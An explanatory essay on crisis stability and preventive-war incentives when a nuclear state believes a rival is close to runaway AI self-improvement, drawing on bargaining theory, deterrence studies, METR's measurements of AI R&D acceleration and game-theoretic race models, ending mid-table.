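# Crisis stability when a rival is believed close to runaway AI self-improvement

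## The situation and the terms needed to discuss it

A confrontation has crisis stability when neither side would gain by attacking first or fears that the other would. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, where planners used it to distinguish weapons that made a crisis more dangerous from weapons that made it less so. Writers on international security now apply it to artificial intelligence, including a confrontation in which one government concludes that a rival is about to build AI powerful enough to upset the balance between them. No such crisis has happened, but most accounts describe one between the United States and China.

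In a simple case, State A's intelligence service reports that State B's leading AI project may be eight weeks from an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Both states have nuclear weapons. State A's leaders have less than two months to choose whether to wait, bargain, sabotage the project or attack it.

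An attack by State A would be preventive, meaning that its purpose is to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. State B is not about to attack anyone. But if State B notices the preparations and hits State A's bombers before they can take off, that attack would be preemptive, meaning that it is made because the other side's own attack seems imminent. A report about a computing project would then have given both governments a reason to strike first.

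### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and Ord (2026) works out its mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AI might, for example, design better chips, make training cheaper, adjust its own weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) or rewrite the software around them.

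Models of the process often start from the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially. If r is below 1, it grows more slowly than exponentially. If r is above 1, it reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The claim is only that such a curve might describe events well for some time before a limit takes over.

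In one version of the model, AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and A stands for how much research labour those chips yield. Then r = 1 + λ − β. The parameter λ is at most 1 and falls below it when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, while β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In this model, growth explodes if λ is larger than β, meaning that extra labour helps more than the depletion of ideas hurts.

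Ord adds that a singularity is possible only if the generation time, the period each trip around the loop takes, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Any minimum above zero rules out a singularity. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of such shrinking in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers whose speed they double, and the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years.

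That result is less reassuring than it may look, because capability can grow very fast without a singularity. If each generation takes three months and adds the square of current capability, capability that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. In practice, State A needs to know which loop State B has found. A loop that depends on new chip factories takes years, so almost none of a cycle would happen in eight weeks, while one that depends on small adjustments to weights and software might repeat several times in that period.

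### Reasons for doubt

Computing power is the most concrete constraint on AI self-improvement. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI can increase research labour without increasing the supply of chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing power matter equally. In this model, finding improvements twice as fast with the same chips takes four times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

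Experiments also take time. Better methods can shorten a training run, but Ord expects the time needed to train each new generation of models to eventually reach a minimum. Chip production adds further delays, especially when a new generation of chips needs a new manufacturing method.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, but reports the sceptics' point that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production before they have much effect. This matters for the eight-week warning, because even if State B's project succeeded on schedule, new missiles or submarines would still need factories, crews and trials. Cyberattacks would skip most of those stages, so the sceptics' point applies less to them.

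### Decisive advantage and the nuclear case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in the level of performance they require. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Rendall and colleagues require performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans on most tasks, and they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Two of State A's analysts could therefore examine the same system and honestly disagree about whether State B has AGI. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

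Neither term describes power between states. The literature uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear rivals. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that such a lead would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. CNAS argues more generally that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might fail.

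Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate, so the number of weapons that would survive an attack matters much more than the size of the arsenal. Two states might each have 200 warheads on land and 100 on submarines that nobody can find. If one destroys all of the other's land-based warheads in a surprise attack, it still faces 100 warheads at sea, enough to ruin its cities, and is far worse off than if it had done nothing. Both sides know this in advance, so neither needs to launch at the first ambiguous radar signal. If the submarines become easy to find, the same arsenals become dangerous, because either side could disarm the other by firing first and may lose everything if it waits.

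Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in his chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat these uses of AI, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures.

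If Fearon is right, State A's deterrent survives State B's success and the eight-week deadline matters much less. If State A's leaders think he is wrong, they will fear that their submarines, which still deter a nuclear attack this month, will stop doing so some months after State B's breakthrough. That fear can make an attack on State B's AI project look attractive, even though an attack on its nuclear forces would be suicidal.

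### Three beliefs that a government might hold

A decision to strike rests on three beliefs, which are easy to run together:

- State B is close to an intelligence explosion.
- Success would give State B a decisive strategic advantage.
- State B would use that advantage against State A, to the point of threatening its survival.

Patell and Guest draw nearly the same distinctions from the adversary's side, asking what it would have to believe about the United States before it took extreme action. The three beliefs call for different expertise, the first from engineers and spies, the second from specialists in submarines and missile defence, and the third from experts on State B's politics.

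Suppose State A's leaders put the chance that the report is right at 50 percent, the chance that success would then be decisive at 30 percent, and the chance that State B would exploit it at 40 percent. Multiplying these gives a 6 percent chance of the outcome they fear. The figures are invented, but they show that the overall risk can be modest even when the report is frightening, and that reassurance on any one point lowers it. Even a 6 percent risk may be intolerable when the outcome is the end of the state. Patell and Guest add that a government might expect its rival's advantage to be temporary, in which case it needs reassurance only until it catches up.

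The crisis can be real even if all three beliefs are false. State B's project may have stalled, or the breakthrough may be physically impossible, but State A's leaders would still have the report and its eight-week timeline. Patell and Guest base their case on this point, arguing that even if AI can never deliver a decisive advantage, the perception that it might can raise the risk of preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear forces, where an unjustified worry about a first strike might still make states quick to launch. If State B's leaders think that State A is about to act, they may hide the project, speed it up or strike first, and State A would see any of these moves as confirmation of its beliefs.

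Better observation would help, but there may be no clear event to observe. CNAS divides the path to AGI into phases, including one in which a single state is "on the cusp", but warns that the phases may blur because AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor visible. Intelligence services have misjudged rivals' weapons programmes that were much easier to see.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

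AI already does a large share of the work of building AI. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. The company says "We are not there yet" about AI that fully designs its own successor. Shipping eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, points to the parts of the job other than coding, which may limit progress however easy code becomes to produce.

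Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They measured progress on an index that merges many benchmarks, and the figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores for Anthropic's models had recently been rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers were included, the increase was 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though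 researchers at Anthropic described early signs of this.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, draws a bold inference from it. If the pace of overall progress has doubled while computing power has grown at its old pace, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. By the squaring rule, that takes four to nine times the labour, and perhaps ten times by now, since the easy ideas have already been found. Anthropic staff informally estimate that the company's internal models speed up their own work about twelve times. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. The arithmetic assumes that labour and chips carry equal weight, and it relies on benchmark tasks with clear answers. Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop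 further acceleration over the next year.

People with good access still disagree about how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. State A's analysts would have less evidence than METR had, and they would be assessing a project that had not given them access.

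The leading companies also have unreleased models. Lorica notes that METR reviewed performance data on unreleased Anthropic models but lacked unrestricted access to the models themselves. Tests of public models therefore understate what the most advanced models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Public models cannot yet fully automate research jobs. The research group Epoch AI gave six public models eleven tasks drawn from its own work and concluded that they could not yet replace its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

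Estimates of the gap between the United States and China rely heavily on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because the strongest of these are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly released closed model first reached the score of today's best open one. By that measure, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. Mantell and Stewart estimate a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more than most subjects in a contest of sabotage.

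These intervals are long compared with the eight weeks State A has in the hypothetical. A follower 93 days behind needs about thirteen weeks of ordinary progress just to reach the leader's present level. But the comparisons cover only published models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could make the American lead longer than it looks. A Chinese company or ministry could also be holding back something better than Kimi, and the figures would not include a secret project of the kind described in State A's report.

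## Why a government might attack before a rival's breakthrough

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives three reasons why even rational governments might fail to do so. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and have reasons to bluff about both. They may want something that they cannot divide. Or they may find terms that suit both of them and still fight because one will later be strong enough to break the deal, which Fearon called a commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisible prizes are also a commitment problem, since two states could draw lots for the prize if each trusted the other to respect the result.

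State A and State B have an extreme commitment problem. State B would gladly promise never to use its AI against State A, and State A would prefer that promise to a war. But State B can't prove how it will behave once it no longer needs State A's goodwill. Patell and Guest add that State B's intentions may change along with its power, because new leaders may take office or the old ones may grow more ambitious.

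### Powell's calculation

In Powell's model, two states divide benefits, such as territory, trade or influence, worth a total of 1 in each period. Each state gives the next period a weight d. If d = 0.9, a benefit next period is worth 90 percent of the same benefit now, and the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − d), or 10.

A state that expects to grow weaker compares war with the best offer its rival could credibly make. The rival can hand over everything in the current period, which is worth 1, and promise concessions in later periods. Those promises are credible only up to the point where the rival would do better by fighting than by keeping them. If the rival will soon be able to take everything, its promises about later periods are worthless, so its best offer is worth 1 in total.

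War now gives the declining state a chance p of winning the whole stream. Suppose that it also pays a cost c in every period, win or lose. War is then worth (p − c)/(1 − d), and the state fights if this exceeds 1, or in other words if

p − c > 1 − d.

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the state attacks if c is below 0.4. At c = 0.2, war is worth 3 and peace at most 1, so the state attacks even though it has only an even chance of winning. At c = 0.45, war is worth 0.5, so the state accepts its decline.

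Powell's own formula treats the cost of war differently, as a share of the benefits that any war destroys, whether it happens now or later. Even if State B became certain to win, it would lose that share by attacking, so it would leave State A that much to avoid a war. With the same p and d, State A attacks only if war would destroy less than two-sevenths of the benefits, or about 29 percent. If State B could instead win later at no cost to itself, which is close to what a decisive strategic advantage means, it would have no reason to leave State A anything. State A would then attack unless war now would destroy at least 80 percent of the benefits. If war would destroy 45 percent, State A would attack only in the second case.

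A faster shift in power also strengthens the incentive to attack. The shift takes one period in the model, and if that period is eight weeks, leaders will value the next period almost as highly as the current one. At d = 0.99, State A fights at any cost below 0.49 under the first formula, because State B can offer only eight weeks of concessions to make up for what State A would lose afterwards.

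These results assume that both sides know all the numbers, including the date of the shift, and that the winner keeps everything for good. These are strong assumptions, and mathematical models of the AI race relax some of them. The last one fits an attack on an AI project badly. If a strike set State B back by a year, State A would face the same choice again next year against an angrier rival. So p must be the chance that a strike ends the threat, which is much lower than the chance that it hits the target.

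State A also can't be sure that the shift is coming. Under Patell and Guest's rule for this case, a threatened state stays at peace as long as the chance of exploitation is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from exploitation. With the illustrative 6 percent risk from the previous section, State A would attack only if its losses from attacking were less than 6 percent of its losses from exploitation. The losses from a nuclear war would be far above that threshold, but State A's leaders might believe that those from a deniable cyberattack would be below it.

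More information does not always calm a crisis. Powell points out that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and that this made it more willing to fight. If State A's fears are correct, confirming the report could remove the last reason to wait.

A state may also attack to escape the expense of staying safe. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the permanent cost might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require it to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He never started such a war. State A would face similar costs if it had to rebuild its submarines and command networks each time State B's AI found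 a new weakness in them.

Citing Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Rendall and colleagues see a historical pattern of states resorting to preventive war when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Copeland's theory concerns strong states in decline, which can fight now but expect to lose the means to do so. A government with a large arsenal and a lagging AI programme would fit that description.

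### How preventive fears can turn into preemptive ones

Preventive fears (about a rival's future strength) and preemptive fears (about an imminent attack) can occur separately. State A might want to stop State B's project even if it is sure that State B has no plans to attack, and two states with equal and unchanging power might still panic over a false alarm.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage can lead to war in much the same way as a shift in power. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. Suppose that war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits and that both states care a great deal about the future. Bargaining then breaks down if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. That gap is close to zero between two states with well-hidden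 nuclear forces. It may be much larger in a contest of cyberattacks, because the side that moves first can use weaknesses that the other has not yet repaired.

Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this "multiplier" effect could increase a small initial chance of attack, even between two rational players who understood their predicament. Suppose State B sees a 5 percent chance that State A will strike. State A knows this and reasons that State B now has some motive to strike first in self-defence. State B can follow that reasoning too, so it raises its estimate to 8 percent, and State A has to respond to the new figure. The estimate has risen even though neither government has become more hostile.

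Some concessions create a further difficulty because they themselves shift the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. If State B tried to calm State A by handing over a copy of its best model, State A would be stronger at the next negotiation and could ask for more. Fearon found in later work that such bargaining need not end in war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. Powell adds that a sudden shift can lead to war, but only if it is large, again at least 25 percentage points if war destroys 20 percent of the benefits. A government could hand over chips in small lots, but model weights are harder to divide because a partial copy is of little use and a complete one transfers the whole capability.

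### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

How much State B could take after a breakthrough depends mostly on whether State A could still retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it could not, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that he expects superintelligent AI to find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, make a more modest case about new technologies in general, warning that a combination of them could allow constant tracking of submarines, mobile missile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and set off an arms race.

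According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which takes the threat of a disarming strike seriously, the attacker would have to track weapons that move and destroy them all within minutes. Mobile launchers, which China and Russia have and the United States does not, are easy to destroy but very hard to track for long enough. Missile silos stay in one place, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and their missiles can launch faster than any other part of the force. If an attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of eliminating each of the three groups (submarines, mobile launchers and silos), there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one group could fire back. A good missile defence would reduce that risk by stopping some of the surviving missiles.

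In his chapter for RAND, Fearon argues that a government could never rely on a disarming strike, because nobody can test one in real conditions and the defender has inexpensive countermeasures. It can build decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. He concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. He worries more that AGI would let small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

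Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, pointing to the size and noise of the oceans and the many ways to hide a mobile launcher. They argued that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the political situation. China has about 600 warheads and would still have about 30 after such a strike. Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming paper, also judges a decisive advantage unlikely on technical grounds, even for the only state with powerful AI.

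Missile defence is expensive and slow to build. According to the forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to be sure of stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Even by the Trump administration's optimistic estimate, its Golden Dome missile shield would take three years to build, and a rival could build more warheads in that time. The essay tentatively concludes that an American lead in AI would probably not defeat China's deterrent, because China has AI of its own and would use each delay to strengthen its forces. This conclusion is less certain for Russia, which has far more warheads but little ability to compete in AI.

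The more serious worry is that AI might find weaknesses faster than governments can repair them. The same essay observes that new nuclear technologies arrived slowly enough during the Cold War for each side to adapt. If the United States had possessed a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to use it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that states need a very long time to modify their strategic systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even the prospect of a new defence could be dangerous. A leading military power that expected others to acquire effective missile defences might feel pressure to strike while it still had the advantage.

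Goldstein and Salib expect that a government afraid of losing its deterrent might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either step would make the arsenal harder to disable but an accidental war more likely.

Fearon's side has the stronger argument for the first months after a breakthrough, when State B would have new designs but few new weapons. Its argument is weaker if State B stayed far ahead for years. Even a working deterrent would not protect everything State A cares about. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state that lost the race could still defend its own territory, but would lose wars fought through allies and much of its influence abroad. That loss would be serious, but much smaller than the conquest Aschenbrenner foresees, and it would justify taking much less risk.

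### How likely an attack is

The fullest study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They assumed rapid progress towards AGI and examined its political effects. They developed a framework of the variables that create pressure for preventive war, considered how each applies to AGI, and worked through three scenarios. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, and found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

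Both findings seem plausible in light of Powell's quantities. Before anyone has AGI, the size of the coming shift in power is uncertain, an attack may not end the rival's programme, and retaliation could be ruinous. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and may have new means of attack that are more likely to succeed and reduce the damage it would suffer. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes such a leader using its advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI development. In the hypothetical, State A might therefore have more to fear from State B after the breakthrough than State B has to fear from State A now.

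The low estimate depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI discusses the study under its other title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI" to the question of whether the race makes war more likely. It adds that advisers face an awkward choice, because a government that understands how much AI could change may prepare better but may also be readier to attack. Karl Mueller also stresses leaders' beliefs in his chapter of the RAND volume. Patell and Guest place the work of Burdette and his co-authors at the low end of published views, and that of Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

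Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Some analysts also expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and some writers think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. AI capabilities are harder to assess than missile stockpiles, so both sides might expect to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so the AI race could also push a crisis there into war.

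The first reason to doubt that a government would attack is weakening, because METR's findings at Anthropic make runaway AI self-improvement harder to dismiss as fiction. The obstacles to a successful attack remain, and they are the stronger reasons to expect restraint.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the risk of attack is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, so that coming second would be intolerable. If this is true, a country that races gives its rival the same reason to fear domination, and therefore a motive to attack before the race ends. Racing also raises the chance that the winner loses control of the system it has built.

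The argument that the race could lead to war is strongest if both governments expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. If neither expects this, the race creates little pressure to attack, but it also loses most of its military purpose. If only one does, that government may race while its rival stays calm, and racing would look safer than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A government can't easily tell which of these situations it is in.

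### What eight weeks allows

State A has to check the report, consult, warn State B, wait for an answer and then act. Suppose it allows three weeks for checking, one for consulting allies and its own legislature, one for preparing and delivering the warning, and two for a reply. That leaves one week to act, with no slack for delays. Three weeks is probably too little time to check the report, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic even with the company's cooperation.

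Each week lost removes options, as this illustrative timetable shows. Waiting is possible throughout.

| Time left | What State A can still try |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks | Negotiated inspection, a warning, sabotage or attack |
| Five weeks | A warning with time for a reply, sabotage or attack |
| Two weeks | Sabotage through access it already has, or attack |
| A few days | Attack with forces already in place |

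The peaceful options disappear first because they need State B's consent, while State A can order an attack alone. If State A spends five weeks verifying the report, it may be left with only its most dangerous options. Acting without verification keeps more options open, but State A may then use them against a project that was never close to success.

State A could save time by preparing an attack while it negotiates. But if State B noticed the preparations, it would have reason to doubt that State A was negotiating in good faith and to consider striking first. To be useful, an attack may also have to come before the eighth week, because once State B has a successful model, it can copy the weights to other sites, and destroying one data centre will achieve much less.

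The eight weeks are only an estimate. State A may have sixteen weeks, which is time for a negotiation it thinks it must skip, or only four, in which case the warning may arrive after the breakthrough. Judgements about time shape the advice leaders receive. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that exercise participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders under time pressure, with huge streams of AI-generated data to absorb, would be especially prone to miscalculation.

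In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would make matters worse. Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so a quicker and more open race could be safer. Brundage replies that speed itself causes harm because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends mostly on openness, but in the hypothetical, State B is moving fast in secret, which leaves State A with little time and little information.

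A warning also needs a channel that both governments trust. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired in February 2026. Governments that have not been talking would have to use part of the eight weeks to establish who speaks for whom and what each side means by its terms.

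State B may answer slowly because it needs time to find out what its engineers have achieved or to agree on a reply. But every week of delay brings its project closer to completion, so State A can't tell whether State B is stalling.

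## What mathematical models of the race predict

In Powell's model, State A can either fight or accept decline. State A could also speed up its own AI project, which Powell's model leaves out. Four models from 2025 and 2026 predict when rival states would race, hold back or sabotage each other. Their predictions are equilibria, pairs of choices in which neither state would do better by changing only its own. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless stated otherwise.

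### When caution becomes possible

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

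Accelerating alone raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Each side then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is the larger quantity, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate. Both would prefer the first.

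Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 30 percent chance of being first. Accelerating alone then adds 0.2 × 80, or 16. State A's expected payoffs are:

| Who accelerates | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 60 |
| Only State A | 66 | 51 |
| Only State B | 34 | 19 |
| Both | 50 | 35 |

In this model, accelerating gives State A a benefit of 16, but State A bears a cost c if either state accelerates. At c = 10, State A should accelerate whatever State B does. At c = 25, it should hold back if State B holds back, but accelerate if State B accelerates, because it will then bear the cost anyway. Holding back therefore makes sense only if State A is at least 64 percent sure (16 divided by 25) that State B is holding back too. A report that State B is eight weeks from an intelligence explosion would lower that confidence,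 and two governments that both preferred caution could end up racing.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries play round after round, with a chance p in each round that nobody reaches AGI. Suppose that each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, and that a country earns r more per round by holding back with its rival than by accelerating alone. Both can then hold back if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < r.

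At c = 10, the term in square brackets is 6. If p is 0.9, r needs to be only about 0.7, but if p is 0.5, r must be more than 6. So in a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. At c = 25, the term is negative, and the case for caution gets stronger as AGI gets closer.

### How mutual sabotage becomes an equilibrium

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, models the United States and China as players who can choose sabotage. In a single round, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both choose sabotage. For example, if mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each country and mutual sabotage 2, while a lone saboteur gets 5 and its victim 1, each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

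This result holds only if sabotage benefits a country even when its rival cooperates. If sabotage often failed, or provoked retaliation that lowered the saboteur's payoff by more than 1, cooperation would also be an equilibrium. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from RAND's work on AGI, disputes that either country could carry out an effective threat of this kind without nuclear weapons.

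Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition fiercer and less stable. One is that an AGI breakthrough might produce "wonder weapons", which would leave the side that held back even worse off. Another is the possibility of a preemptive strike, which gives both sides a reason to move early.

Repetition, the third complication, often helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other for cheating. In the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, a threat to accelerate permanently can keep both countries slow, provided that AGI is probably many rounds away and mutual caution leaves both better off in the meantime. But the threat loses its force if a breakthrough could soon end the game. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If both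 governments believed in an eight-week deadline, they would be close to that situation.

Cooperation becomes possible again when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend). If sabotage by either side in the example led to an expected loss of 2 for each country, a lone saboteur would get 3 instead of 5, less than the 4 it could get by cooperating. Root sees this as a possible basis for cooperation on nonproliferation.

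### Why fear of catastrophe might not slow a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts later, when two states are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. AGI has a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. It works safely with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whoever built it. The leader also pays I to deploy. The expected payoffs are:

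- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A state in that range deploys AGI even though it expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

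If V = 100, S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 500, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each state would rather lead. Leading is better than following whenever V is above 12.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 137.5. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 262.5 and does not change the first. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, even if it made governments more afraid.

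A nuclear first strike is different because a state that refrains stays at peace, which Tan values at roughly zero. If π is now the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and D the loss if it fails, a state attacks only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. With the same numbers, this threshold is 137.5, and doubling D raises it to 262.5. Fear of catastrophe therefore deters a first strike, since the state can avoid the catastrophe by waiting.

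State A's crisis combines the two cases, because State A may believe that peace leads to State B's AGI. If it expects to lose 100 by waiting, its threshold for a nuclear strike falls from 137.5 to 12.5. These figures assume an 80 percent chance of disarming State B, which is very generous. At 5 percent, which is closer to the odds for a state facing hidden submarines, the threshold falls only from 9,700 to 7,700. Survivable nuclear forces would still deter State A, even if it badly feared State B's AI.

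### When the frontrunner and the laggard would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence between two states of unequal ability. Each chooses to race or pause. There is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI experts, and no chance if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is therefore the winner's advantage, and C is the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win.

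If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built and what it would take. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state whose rival is pausing will pause too if

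C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))Q − 1.

A state whose rival is racing will pause only if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)Q − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which Roussel and colleagues use in their main case, the formulas give these minimum values of C for a pause:

| Lead (Δ) | Frontrunner, rival pausing | Laggard, rival pausing | Frontrunner, rival racing | Laggard, rival racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
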